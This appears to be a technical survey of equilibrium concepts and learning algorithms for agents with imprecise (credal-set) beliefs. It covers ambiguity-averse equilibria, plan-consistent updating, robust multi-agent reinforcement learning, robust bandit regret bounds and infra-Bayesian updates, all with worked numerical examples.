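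However, there are infinitely many undominated algorithms, and minimising swap regret does not always lead to the most useful one. In the prisoner's dilemma, it means defecting almost always. If the opponent has the usual rewards, the learner then earns about 1 per round. It could have earned about 2 by committing to tit-for-tat, because a patient opponent would respond by cooperating. If the opponent likes to cooperate whatever happens, the learner earns about 3 by defecting and 2 with tit-for-tat. Neither algorithm dominates the other, and the better choice depends on what the learner believes about its opponent.

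## Equilibrium when players hold imprecise beliefs about each other

Whether a player should commit to tit-for-tat depends on what it believes about its opponent, and that belief may be too vague to express as a single probability distribution. In the 1990s, several economists proposed definitions of equilibrium for games in which every player's belief is a credal set. These definitions mostly concern games played once. They specify which beliefs and choices are consistent with each other, but not how players would come to hold those beliefs.

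### Four definitions

In a Nash equilibrium, every player best-responds to a belief about the others, and that belief is exactly right. When beliefs are sets, it is less clear what being right should mean. Klibanoff (1996), in *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games*, requires only that the set contain the truth. Let Bᵢ be player i's credal set over the other players' actions. Strategies σ₁, …, σₙ and beliefs B₁, …, Bₙ form an equilibrium with uncertainty aversion if, for every player i,

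σᵢ maximises min over p in Bᵢ of rᵢ(σᵢ, p), and σ₋ᵢ ∈ Bᵢ,

where σᵢ may be randomised and σ₋ᵢ is what the others actually do. If every Bᵢ contains just one distribution, this is a Nash equilibrium. If every Bᵢ contains all distributions, each player makes its maximin choice. In the stag hunt, the shared intervals that stayed consistent with the play they produced were equilibria in Klibanoff's sense.

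*Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty* (Lo, 1995) gives a stricter definition. In Lo's Beliefs Equilibrium, every distribution that player j considers possible for player i must be a best response for i, given i's own credal set. Lo reasons that if j knows i's beliefs and knows that i is rational, j can rule out every other distribution. In the stag hunt, a hunter whose interval reaches below 3/4 strictly prefers rabbit, so the partner must be certain that this hunter will choose rabbit. If both intervals lie above 3/4, each hunter must be certain that the other will choose stag. The only intervals wider than a single point that two hunters can share in Lo's equilibrium start at exactly 3/4, where every mixture is a best response.

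Dow and Werlang (1993), in *Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty*, define an equilibrium for two players whose beliefs are non-additive probabilities, which need not add up to 1. For players who dislike ambiguity, such a belief corresponds to a credal set. In terms of credal sets, the definition requires a set Eᵢ of actions for each player i. At least one distribution in the opponent's credal set must give Eᵢ probability 1, and none may give probability 1 to a smaller part of it. Each action in Eᵢ must be at least as good in the worst case as any other single action.

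Marinacci (2000), in *Ambiguous games*, also starts from non-additive beliefs, but makes the amount of ambiguity part of the description of the game. This makes it harder to prove that an equilibrium exists. If players may have any credal sets, every Nash equilibrium counts as an equilibrium, so Nash's theorem already proves existence. Marinacci proved that an equilibrium exists for any given amount of ambiguity, even if the amount varies between events. *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* explains that he also defined the support of a belief, the set of actions that a player expects from its opponent, differently from Dow and Werlang. In his definition, an action is in the support only if every distribution in the credal set gives it positive probability.

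| Definition | What a belief is about | Must it contain the others' actual strategies? | Can players gain by randomising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow and Werlang | The opponent's action | No, but the actions in its support must be best for the opponent | No, they compare single actions |
| Klibanoff | The actions of all other players, possibly correlated | Yes | Yes |
| Lo | The actions of all other players, limited to their best responses | No, a player may choose any best response, even one outside the others' sets | Yes |
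| Marinacci | The opponent's action, with a given amount of ambiguity | No, but the actions in its support must be best for the opponent | No, they compare single actions |

### One game under three definitions

Lo uses a small game from Dow and Werlang to show how much the definitions differ. The first player chooses up or down, and the second chooses left or right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
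| Up | −2, −2 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Suppose the first player believes that the probability of right lies in [0.6, 0.9]. The worst case for up is a probability of 0.6, and the worst case for down is 0.9. Both give an expected reward of −0.8. If the player tosses a fair coin to choose between up and down, its expected reward is −0.5 whatever the probability of right. The second player faces the same numbers if it believes that the probability of down lies in [0.6, 0.9].

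These beliefs are an equilibrium under Dow and Werlang's definition, because both actions are equally good when players cannot randomise. They are not an equilibrium under Lo's definition, because tossing a fair coin is strictly better than any other strategy, but each player thinks the other's probability must be between 0.6 and 0.9. They also fail Klibanoff's definition, because both players would toss fair coins and 0.5 is outside that range.

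Other intervals give different results:

| Interval that both players hold | Dow and Werlang | Klibanoff | Lo |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.75 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| [0.6, 0.9] | equilibrium | no | no |
| [0.5, 0.9] | no | equilibrium | no |
| [0, 1] | equilibrium | equilibrium | no |

With the interval [0.5, 0.9], both players toss fair coins and both beliefs contain the truth, but this is not a Nash equilibrium. If the first player knew that the second was tossing a fair coin, it would choose down and expect a payoff of 0 instead of −0.5. A true but imprecise belief can therefore lead a player to a choice it would regret if it knew more.

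Lo attributes the disagreement about randomising to the order in which players think the choices are made. A coin toss protects a player against every possibility at once if the opponent has already chosen, but not if the opponent chooses after the coin lands. The same distinction determines whether Murphy can see the coin.

### What ambiguity changes

Klibanoff shows that worst-case players can behave differently in games that a Bayesian would treat as identical. In his example, two players each choose A or B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. A player whose credal set contains all distributions does best to choose A with probability 1/3, which guarantees an expected reward of 2/3. Now add 1 to each player's reward whenever the other player chooses A. Neither player can influence its own bonus, so the best responses to any precise belief stay the same, and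 so do the Nash equilibria. But B now gives 1 for certain, while A gives 3 or 0, so the same worst-case player chooses B.

Mixing two actions cannot be strictly better than both if the same distribution in the credal set is the worst case for both actions. This is why a hunter gains nothing from randomising, while a player of matching pennies can benefit from it.

Klibanoff's definition also lets a player doubt that its opponent is rational. In another of his games, up earns the first player more than down whatever the second does. The second player's best reply to up is right, which earns 2, while left earns 0. If the first player chooses down, however, right costs the second player 100 and left earns 4. Two players who know that both are rational end up at up and right. If the second player instead holds the widest credal set, it chooses left with probability 51/53, which guarantees 4/53.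 This is an equilibrium in Klibanoff's sense, because the belief contains the truth. (He also proposes a refinement that excludes beliefs of this kind.)

Lo proved that his equilibrium holds if the players know each other's reward functions and beliefs and know that everyone is rational. The learners in the open problem do not know each other's rewards, so Klibanoff's condition suits them better. His condition resembles the requirement that at least one of a robust learner's hypotheses allow the true environment. But it rules out little. Lo points out that in every two-player game, complete ignorance on both sides is an equilibrium under both Klibanoff's definition and Dow and Werlang's.

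Under Lo's stricter definition, play stays close to the usual theory. In a two-player game, the credal sets in any Beliefs Equilibrium contain a Nash equilibrium, and every best response to the credal sets is also a best response to that equilibrium. An observer who saw only the players' choices in this one game could not tell that their beliefs were imprecise. The players also don't benefit from the imprecision, because no player's worst-case payoff exceeds the payoff it would expect with the precise beliefs of that Nash equilibrium.

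Ambiguity about rewards can make both players better off. Lo's example, a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, works with these numbers. The rewards are the usual ones, except that the reward for defecting alone depends on the state. In state X, the first player would get 5 for defecting alone and the second would get 0, and in state Y the reverse holds. Both players believe that the probability of X lies in [0.3, 0.7]. For each of them, defecting alone has a worst-case value of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so cooperating with a cooperator is better.

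If the players instead agreed on a precise probability π for X, defecting alone would be worth 5π to the first and 5(1 − π) to the second. These values add up to 5, so defecting alone would be worth more than 2 to at least one player. That player would defect whatever the other did, and the other would then defect too. Credal sets allow cooperation because each player can use the end of the interval that gives its own defection the lowest value. But the ambiguity here is about the state of nature, and each player is certain of what the other will do.

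Ambiguity can also affect cooperation when a game is repeated. Dow and Werlang show that under ambiguity, the standard backward-induction argument against cooperating can fail in a prisoner's dilemma played exactly twice. According to that argument, if the number of rounds is common knowledge, both players will defect in the second round whatever has happened, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the first.

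### When new information overturns a plan

When a game is repeated, agents also need a way to update their credal sets. The usual method applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. In the earlier coin example, this left the agent with no reason to keep to its plan, and updating this way can even reverse a plan.

An example that Klibanoff takes from Ellsberg can illustrate this. An urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the player wins a prize. Otherwise, the player learns only that it is not yellow, bets on red or black, and wins the prize if the bet is right.

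Before the draw, the plan to bet on red wins with a red or yellow ball, so its chance of winning is exactly 2/3. The plan to bet on black wins with a black or yellow ball, so its chance could be as low as 1/3, if there are no yellow balls. The player therefore plans to bet on red.

Now the player learns that the ball is not yellow. If the urn contains 60 red balls, the chance of black is 30/90, or 1/3. If it contains none, the ball is certainly black. So the chance of black lies in [1/3, 1] and the chance of red in [0, 2/3]. The worst case is 1/3 for black and 0 for red, so the player abandons its plan and bets on black. The original plan was safe because fewer red balls would mean more yellow ones, but the player no longer counts the prize it would have won if the ball had been yellow.

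A player that foresees this knows that it will in effect follow the plan to bet on black, whose guaranteed chance of winning is only half as high. A better update rule does not solve the problem in general. As Klibanoff notes, Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton showed in 1993 that no update rule for credal sets guarantees consistency under worst-case choice.

In 2003, Epstein and Martin Schneider identified a condition on credal sets, rectangularity, under which applying Bayes' rule to every distribution never reverses a plan. A credal set is rectangular if it contains every combination of the possible probabilities of what the player will learn first with the possible probabilities of what comes afterwards. The urn's credal set is not rectangular. Let y be the chance of yellow and b the chance of black if the ball is not yellow. The urn allows y from 0 to 2/3 and b from 1/3 to 1, but only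 in combinations where (1 − y)b = 1/3, because one third of the balls are black.

To make the set rectangular, the player has to drop that equation and treat the number of black balls as unknown, although it knows that there are 30. The set then includes y = 2/3 with b = 1/3, which gives black a probability of 1/9, and y = 0 with b = 1, which makes black certain. The worst-case chance of winning with the plan to bet on red is now 0, because the urn might contain neither yellow nor red balls. The player therefore plans to bet on black and keeps to the plan, but can guarantee only a 1/3 chance of winning instead of 2/3.

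Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the player were going to learn whether the ball was red, it would need a different set. In a repeated game, a hypothesis may likewise link what an opponent does after one history to what it would do after another. A player that needs a rectangular set may have to give up such links, but it can keep them if it commits to a policy in advance or uses the infra-Bayesian update.

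### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

Even a player that updates consistently learns only from what it observes. In a self-confirming equilibrium, every player best-responds to its belief, and that belief agrees with everything the player observes in the long run but may be wrong about what would happen if the player acted differently. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a player's forecasts of the play it observes may also be wrong.

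*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) proved that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as players become more averse to ambiguity. A player who repeats one action in a stable environment learns the distribution of that action's rewards. Untried actions remain ambiguous, and a player who is more averse to ambiguity values them less. The player may then keep choosing the familiar action forever, which Battigalli and colleagues compare to status quo bias.

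Imprecise beliefs can support an equilibrium that no precise belief would. For example, a player can either stay out of a game and earn 0.4, or bet on whether an opponent will show heads or tails and earn 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It sees the opponent's choice only if it bets. Whatever precise probability the player gives to heads, one of the two bets wins with probability at least 1/2, so a Bayesian always bets. With the credal set [0, 1], each bet has a worst case of 0, so a player that cannot randomise stays out. It then never sees the opponent's choice, so nothing contradicts its belief.

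Players need not go all the way to the worst case for this to happen. In *Selfconfirming Equilibrium and Uncertainty* (2011), an earlier version of the paper, Battigalli and colleagues use a model of ambiguity aversion that can vary in strength. The player has a prior μ over possible distributions P and maximises

E_μ[φ(E_P[r])],

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the player is an ordinary Bayesian, and the more strongly φ curves downwards, the more the player dislikes ambiguity. Suppose the player thinks it equally likely that the opponent always shows heads or always shows tails, and φ is the square root. A bet is then worth ½√1 + ½√0 = ½. A certain reward of 0.25 would have the same value, since √0.25 = ½, so the player prefers the 0.4 from staying out.

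Worst-case choice is the limit of extreme ambiguity aversion, and the self-confirming equilibria of players who choose this way are called Waldean, after the statistician Abraham Wald. Battigalli and colleagues show that every Nash equilibrium is a Bayesian self-confirming equilibrium, that every Bayesian one is also an equilibrium for players with some ambiguity aversion, and that all of these are Waldean.

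The same can happen in a repeated game where players see every action. After a long run of mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the first player cannot tell whether the second is playing tit-for-tat or would defect whatever happened.

The player could find out which policy it faces by cooperating once. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, the player gets 0 in that round and can get 2 in every later round by continuing to cooperate, for a discounted average of 2γ. If the opponent always defects, the player gets 0 once and can then return to defecting, for an average of γ. Never cooperating gives an average of 1. With γ = 0.9, a Bayesian tries cooperation if it gives tit-for-tat a probability above 1/9. With γ = 0.99, about 1/100 is enough. A player whose credal set doesn't restrict the probability of either policy never tries cooperation, however patient it is, because the worst case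 is γ and defecting guarantees 1.

A robust learner can avoid this trap if it treats the two policies as separate hypotheses and gives each a prior probability. It then weighs the possible gain against the small loss, as a Bayesian would. If a single hypothesis allows both policies, Murphy can always choose permanent defection, and the learner has no reason to experiment. What a robust learner tries therefore depends on which uncertainties it puts in its prior and which in its credal sets. Battigalli and colleagues describe where learning can converge, but their result does not show whether such learners would converge at all.

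### Robust Markov games

Machine learning researchers have combined worst-case choice with equilibrium in robust Markov games, a different setting for which they have algorithms with proven guarantees. A Markov game has several states, and the current state and the players' actions determine the probabilities of the next state. In the robust version, players do not fully trust these probabilities. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024) gives each player i an uncertainty set around a nominal model P⁰, and the player evaluates every policy by the worst transitions in that set.

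Let Uᵢ(s, a) be player i's set for state s and joint action a. If the players follow a joint policy π, the value of state s to player i in round t is

Vᵢ,ₜ(s) = E over a from π of [rᵢ(s, a) + min over P in Uᵢ(s, a) of Σ P(s′) Vᵢ,ₜ₊₁(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For example, suppose the nominal model leads with probability 0.8 to a state worth 4 and otherwise to a state worth 0. If the true probabilities may be off by up to 0.1, the player counts on 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 instead of 3.2.

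Robust Nash equilibria and robust coarse correlated equilibria are defined like the ordinary kinds, except that each player compares worst-case values. Most results concern robust coarse correlated equilibria, because robust Nash equilibria take a lot of computation to find, especially with more than two players, as *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

The formula takes a separate minimum for each state and joint action. This is a form of rectangularity, since the worst transition in one situation does not limit the worst transition in another. Rectangularity lets an algorithm work backwards from the last round, and *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) adopts it for that reason. The drawback, as with the urn, is that the sets cannot express known links between different transitions.

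Much of the recent work studies how many observed transitions an algorithm needs to find an approximate equilibrium. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players, so ten players with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, joint actions in every state. An earlier result cited in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound that depends instead on the sum of the players' action counts, which is 50 in this example. The bound also contains the factors H⁶, S and 1/ε⁴, where H is the number of rounds, S the number of states and ε the permitted error. But the result relies on uncertainty sets that depend on the players' policies.

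*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) avoids the exponential growth while using the standard sets. The bound depends on the action sets only through the size of the largest one, which is five in the example. It also contains the factors S, H⁵ and 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by at least 16. The algorithm is given the rewards and a simulator that can sample the nominal transitions for any state and joint action. With high probability, it returns a policy that is an approximate robust coarse correlated equilibrium from every starting state.

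Other work relaxes some of these conditions. In *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, the players learn by playing, without a simulator. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) handles large state spaces by assuming the game has linear structure. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) studies players who care about their long-run average reward.

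*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) replaces Nash equilibrium with a concept in which players are risk-averse and optimise imperfectly. This gives a unique solution that changes smoothly with the estimated payoffs. In the experiments, the resulting policies performed better than Nash-based ones with partners they had not trained with. This is closer to the problem of meeting strangers, but the agents are still trained towards a particular equilibrium chosen by the algorithm's designers.

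These convergence results do not show how robust learners behave when they play each other, because the uncertainty is about how the environment responds to the players' actions. When a player checks whether it could gain by deviating, it takes the others' policies as given and lets only the transitions vary. An ordinary repeated game has only one state, so its transitions are certain. Its robust Nash equilibria are therefore ordinary Nash equilibria, and its robust coarse correlated equilibria are ordinary coarse correlated equilibria.

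The sample bounds assume that all observations come from the same nominal model P⁰. This assumption fails if a player treats the others as part of the environment and they are learning too. Their behaviour then helps to determine the transitions, so P⁰ changes as they respond to the player's own behaviour. Policy-dependent uncertainty sets do not remove this difficulty, because they start from the others' current policies, which a robust learner would have to discover.

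## What a single learner with imprecise hypotheses can guarantee

A robust learner that meets other players has no simulator or nominal model of them, so it has to learn how they behave by playing. Since 2024, Kosoy and her colleagues have proved a series of regret bounds for a single learner whose environment may respond in any way that the true hypothesis allows.

### The robust bandit

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. A robust bandit has a set X of arms, a set D of outcomes, a known reward function r(x, y) and a class H of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h assigns to every arm x a credal set h(x) over the outcomes. In Kosoy and Pathak's definition, an adversary first picks a true hypothesis h* from H and keeps it secret. Each of the T rounds then has four steps:

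1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution P in h*(x).
3. Chance draws an outcome y from P, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives r(x, y).

The adversary may pick a different distribution every time, based on everything that has happened so far. The highest expected reward that arm x guarantees is v*(x) = min over P in h*(x) of E_P[r(x, y)], and V* is the highest v*(x) of any arm. The learner's regret is T·V* minus its expected total reward.

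Adversarial bandit theory uses no hypotheses and measures external regret, the gap between the learner's reward and that of the best fixed arm in hindsight. With finitely many arms, low external regret is a stronger guarantee than low regret against V*. The arm that attains V* has an expected reward of at least V* in every round, whatever the adversary does, so the best fixed arm earns at least T·V*. Exp3, a version of multiplicative weights for learners that see only the reward of the arm they picked, has external regret of order √(KT) for K arms, up to logarithmic factors, so its regret against V* is no larger.

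Hypotheses become useful when there are too many arms to try. If an arm is a whole policy for a block of rounds, the number of arms grows very quickly with the length of the block. With two actions per player, there are 2³¹, or about two billion, deterministic ways to play five rounds in response to an opponent's moves. Agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and compare the learner with the best policy in some class, become useless for classes of this size because the regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites an even worse result for environments with several states, where regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Comparing the learner with V* avoids this.

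V* is a modest benchmark, but a learner can often do better than the worst case of any one hypothesis, because several hypotheses may be true at once. For example, "the partner hunts stag at least half the time" and "the partner hunts stag in every even round" can both be true. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis in its class earns at least nearly as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

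### An opponent in the adversary's role

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) shows how a game with an opponent fits this framework. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies doesn't know whether winning with heads pays 1 or 3. All other wins pay 1, and a loss costs 1. Each arm is a probability with which the matcher can show heads, and the outcome consists of both players' actions and the reward. Each hypothesis specifies the matcher's payoffs but doesn't restrict the opponent's behaviour, so the opponent takes the place of the adversary. The opponent may know the matcher's probability of showing heads but cannot see which side is drawn.

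If heads pays 3, the matcher does best to show heads with probability 1/3. Its expected payoff is then 1/3 whichever side the opponent shows, so V* is 1/3. If heads pays 1, V* is 0. A learner with vanishing regret per round earns at least 1/3 per round when heads pays 3, even against an opponent who knows the game and the learner's algorithm.

In the open problem about several robust learners, the hypotheses restrict the opponent's behaviour instead, and the adversary chooses whatever the true hypothesis does not specify.

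### The first bound for infinitely many arms

Kosoy's 2024 thesis gives an algorithm for classes of hypotheses with a linear structure. In one example, a city chooses the durations of its traffic lights each day (the arms) and observes the number of trips on each road (the outcome). A hypothesis fixes the expected number of trips on one road and the expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema. The residents may split this total between the two destinations however they like, and the split may change abruptly when a light becomes slightly longer. Their behaviour is too irregular for the usual bandit methods, but the city can learn the two fixed numbers.

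The thesis makes four assumptions:

- Each credal set restricts only the expected outcome.
- The restrictions are linear equations, such as the fixed total in the traffic example.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too steeply.
- The equations depend linearly on the unknown parameters.

The second assumption excludes a simple hypothesis from earlier in this report, that a partner hunts stag with a probability in [0.5, 0.9]. An interval is a pair of inequalities, and Kosoy found that simple bandits with such hypotheses often have poor regret bounds. This is not a problem in a single round of the stag hunt, where Exp3 is enough because there are only two arms.

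The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses not yet excluded by the evidence. It picks the one with the highest worst-case reward and repeats the best arm for that hypothesis until it has enough data to shrink the set substantially. Either the arm earns at least that reward on average, or the shortfall helps the learner exclude hypotheses. Its regret after T rounds is at most of order Z²·√T for Z unknown parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors and some other properties of the problem. Regret per round therefore falls like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. In some problems where the best arm is clearly separated from the others, total regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

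One of the omitted properties, which Kosoy calls the sine, measures the angle at which the permitted outcomes meet the boundary of the outcome set. Suppose the outcome set is a disc of radius 1 and the permitted outcomes lie on a straight line through it. If the line passes 0.99 from the centre, the segment inside the disc is about 0.28 long. Moving the line outwards by 0.01 shrinks this segment to a point. A tiny error in estimating the line can therefore greatly change the worst case, so the bound is larger when the angle is small.

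### Which classes are learnable

Appel and Kosoy replaced the linear assumptions with a general test of whether a class of robust hypotheses is learnable. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for precise hypotheses. The coefficient measures how much a learner may still lose under hypotheses it cannot easily distinguish from its current forecast.

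Let M̄ be the forecast, which gives a distribution of outcomes for each action, and let v_M̄(a) be the expected reward of action a according to that forecast. For a hypothesis M, let V_M be its best worst-case value, and let D(M̄(a), M(a)) be the distance from the forecast for action a to the nearest distribution that M allows. (Appel and Kosoy use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are.) Their "fuzzy" coefficient is

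dec(ε) = min over p, max over μ of E[V_M − v_M̄(a)], subject to E[D(M̄(a), M(a))²] ≤ ε².

The learner picks its action probabilities p, and the weights μ on the hypotheses sum to at most 1. A hypothesis far from the forecast can receive only a small weight, so it contributes little to the loss. For a class of hypotheses, dec(ε) is the coefficient under the least favourable forecast.

Their algorithm makes a forecast in every round and then picks the p that attains the minimum. A forecast can fail by lying outside what the true hypothesis allows, or by lying inside and still being too optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis implies that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the forecast is always 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the true hypothesis, but the learner always overestimates the reward by 0.1.

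The forecasting method prevents both errors by working like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, which gains wealth if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts keep falling outside it. A pessimistic bettor gains if the forecasts overestimate rewards. The method sets each forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, so no bettor can keep gaining and neither error can persist. With a finite class H, the squared errors of the first kind add up to at most β = ln(2|H|/δ), except with probability δ. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.001, β is 14.5, and doubling the number of hypotheses adds only 0.7.

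The total regret is at most

2T·dec(√(β/T)) + α + 2Tδ,

where α bounds the total overestimation and grows like √T. If dec(ε) is proportional to ε, the regret is of order √T, apart from logarithms. If it is proportional to √ε, the bound is of order T^(3/4), while Appel and Kosoy's lower bound is close to √T, so the true rate in such cases remains unknown. But the two bounds suffice to decide whether regret can stay below some power of T smaller than T itself. It can if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough forecasting method exists. It cannot if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

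For robust linear bandits, this theory reduces the factor Z² in Kosoy's bound to Z. With ten unknown parameters, the factor is 10 instead of 100.

The second application is closer to a repeated game and has several states. Each episode lasts H steps, and there are S states and A actions. In every state, each action has a credal set over the reward and the next state, and the learner does not know these sets in advance. Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order H·√(S³AT) over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors, provided the total rewards of an episode satisfy a certain bound. The best earlier regret bound, from research on learning against other agents, grew with T^(2/3). After a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. Appel and Kosoy did not limit their algorithm's computing time, so nobody knows a fast algorithm with the new rate.

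Imprecise hypotheses can be harder to learn than precise ones, even when there are no rewards or probabilities. In Kosoy (2025), *Ambiguous Online Learning*, the learner predicts a set of possible labels in each round. A prediction is correct if it contains the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis excludes. Suppose a partner always hunts stag on one day of the week and does as it likes on the other six. If the learner has seven hypotheses, one for each day, the partner can force it to make six mistakes. With seven precise hypotheses, a learner can make at most two mistakes by always predicting what the majority of the remaining hypotheses predict. Kosoy proves that, for any hypothesis class, the smallest achievable number of mistakes over T rounds is constant, grows like √T or grows like T, up to logarithmic factors.

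### An algorithm that runs in polynomial time

A regret bound is of little practical use if the learner needs an astronomical amount of computation to pick its next arm. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a class that a learner can handle in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at most like a fixed power of T and of the size of the problem. The arms and the expected outcomes each form a ball, a disc in two dimensions, and the reward is linear in both. For arm x, the true hypothesis allows every expected outcome m that satisfies

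Cm + Bx + d = 0,

where the learner knows neither the matrices B and C nor the vector d. As in the earlier bound, the solutions must not come too close to merely touching the edge of the ball.

Their simpler algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3). It joins the number 1, the arm and the expected outcome into one vector w = (1, x, m). The equation then means that w lies in a certain flat subspace L, which the learner tries to find out about. Observed averages are noisy, so the learner cannot add a new direction to its picture of L with certainty. It keeps an ellipsoid instead, which is tiny at first and grows in the directions it has observed. The learner divides the T rounds into blocks of n rounds and repeats these steps:

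1. For every arm x, find the outcomes m for which (1, x, m) lies in the ellipsoid. These are the outcomes the learner currently considers possible.
2. If some arm has no such outcome, pick that arm. Otherwise, find the worst reward among each arm's possible outcomes and pick the arm for which it is highest.
3. Play this arm for the whole block and average the outcomes to get ȳ.
4. If (1, x, ȳ) lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid in that direction. If it lies inside, change nothing.

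In effect, the learner assumes that the adversary can do only what it has done before, or something similar, so it tends to overrate its arms. This does no harm unless the adversary behaves worse than expected, and then the learner learns something new. In the traffic example, if the residents always divided their trips evenly, the city would never learn that they could all go to the beach, but it would be no worse off for not knowing.

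The regret bound comes from counting the two kinds of blocks. An average over n rounds has an error of about 1/√n. If the ellipsoid stays the same, the learner earned at least what it expected, which is at least V* minus about 1/√n per round. The whole block then costs at most about √n. If the ellipsoid grows, the block may cost as much as n times the range of the rewards. But each enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log n blocks can be of this kind. The total is about

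n·log n + (T/n)·√n = n·log n + T/√n.

Setting n = T^(2/3) balances the two terms. For a million rounds, this gives 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret of about 10,000, up to constants and logarithms.

The faster algorithm scores an arm by considering every outcome in the ball, with a penalty for those far outside the ellipsoid. After each round, it computes the average outcome of the current block and ends the block if this average deviates too much for the number of rounds played, instead of waiting for a fixed number of rounds. A large deviation therefore ends a block after a few rounds, and the total regret falls to the order of √T. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is the best possible rate. Kosoy and Pathak write that the AI model GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, found the improvement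 from T^(2/3) to √T.

The hard computation in both algorithms is choosing an arm, which requires maximising a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn the minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation problem. This problem is not convex, but Daniel Bienstock had already found a polynomial-time method for problems of its form.

Small changes to the class make the problem NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for many problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces), or if the equations may be trilinear in the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters. In each case, finding the best arm is hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis.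 Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

The simplex matters for games because the possible probability distributions over an opponent's finitely many actions form a simplex. The hardness result concerns how computing time grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't rule out efficient computation in small games. But it means the new algorithm does not simply carry over to opponents with many possible actions or plans.

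### Keeping a plan after new information

In the bandits above, a hypothesis treats every round or episode alike. When a learner plans across many rounds, the usual way of updating credal sets can make it abandon its plan. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by attaching a constant to every distribution.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the version that they implemented. A belief is a set of pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is a constant. If f is the total reward as a function of the history, a pair values a policy at

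λ·E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent judges the policy by the lowest value that any pair gives it. At the start, every λ is 1 and every b is 0, so this is ordinary worst-case choice over a credal set. When the agent observes an event L, it keeps only the part of λμ in which L happens. It adds to b the expected reward from the part in which L does not happen:

b becomes b + λ·E_μ[(1 − L)·f],

where L stands for 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Finally, the agent rescales all pairs in the same way, which doesn't change how it ranks policies.

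In the earlier fair-coin example, the agent planned to call tails whatever happened, but lost its reason to do so once it saw heads. With the new update, the first environment gets the constant 0.5, since the agent would have earned 1 after tails and tails had probability 1/2. The second gets 0.25, since the agent would have earned 0.5 after tails. The heads branch keeps a weight of 1/2 in both environments.

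| Call after heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | ½ × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | ½ × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Heads | ½ × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | ½ × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent calls tails, as planned. Each plan has the same worst case as in the original comparison, because the update only moves part of the plan's value into the constant. The same happens with Ellsberg's urn. If y is the chance of yellow, a player who learns that the ball is not yellow values a bet on red at (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3 and a bet on black at 1/3 + y, which could be as low as 1/3. The player therefore sticks with red, without having to forget how many black balls the urn holds.

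When each hypothesis is a single distribution and the agent averages them using prior weights, the infra-Bayesian update leads to the same choices as Bayes' rule.

### Hypotheses with memory

A hypothesis needs some memory of the game to describe an opponent that reacts. An infra-regular decision process (infra-RDP) has a finite set S of states and a starting state s₀. For each state s and action a, it gives a credal set B(s, a) over the next observation o. A fixed rule then determines the next state from s, a and o, so a learner can always work out which state it would be in under the hypothesis. In a repeated game, the observations are the other players' actions. A robust bandit with finitely many possible outcomes corresponds to infra-RDPs with one state.

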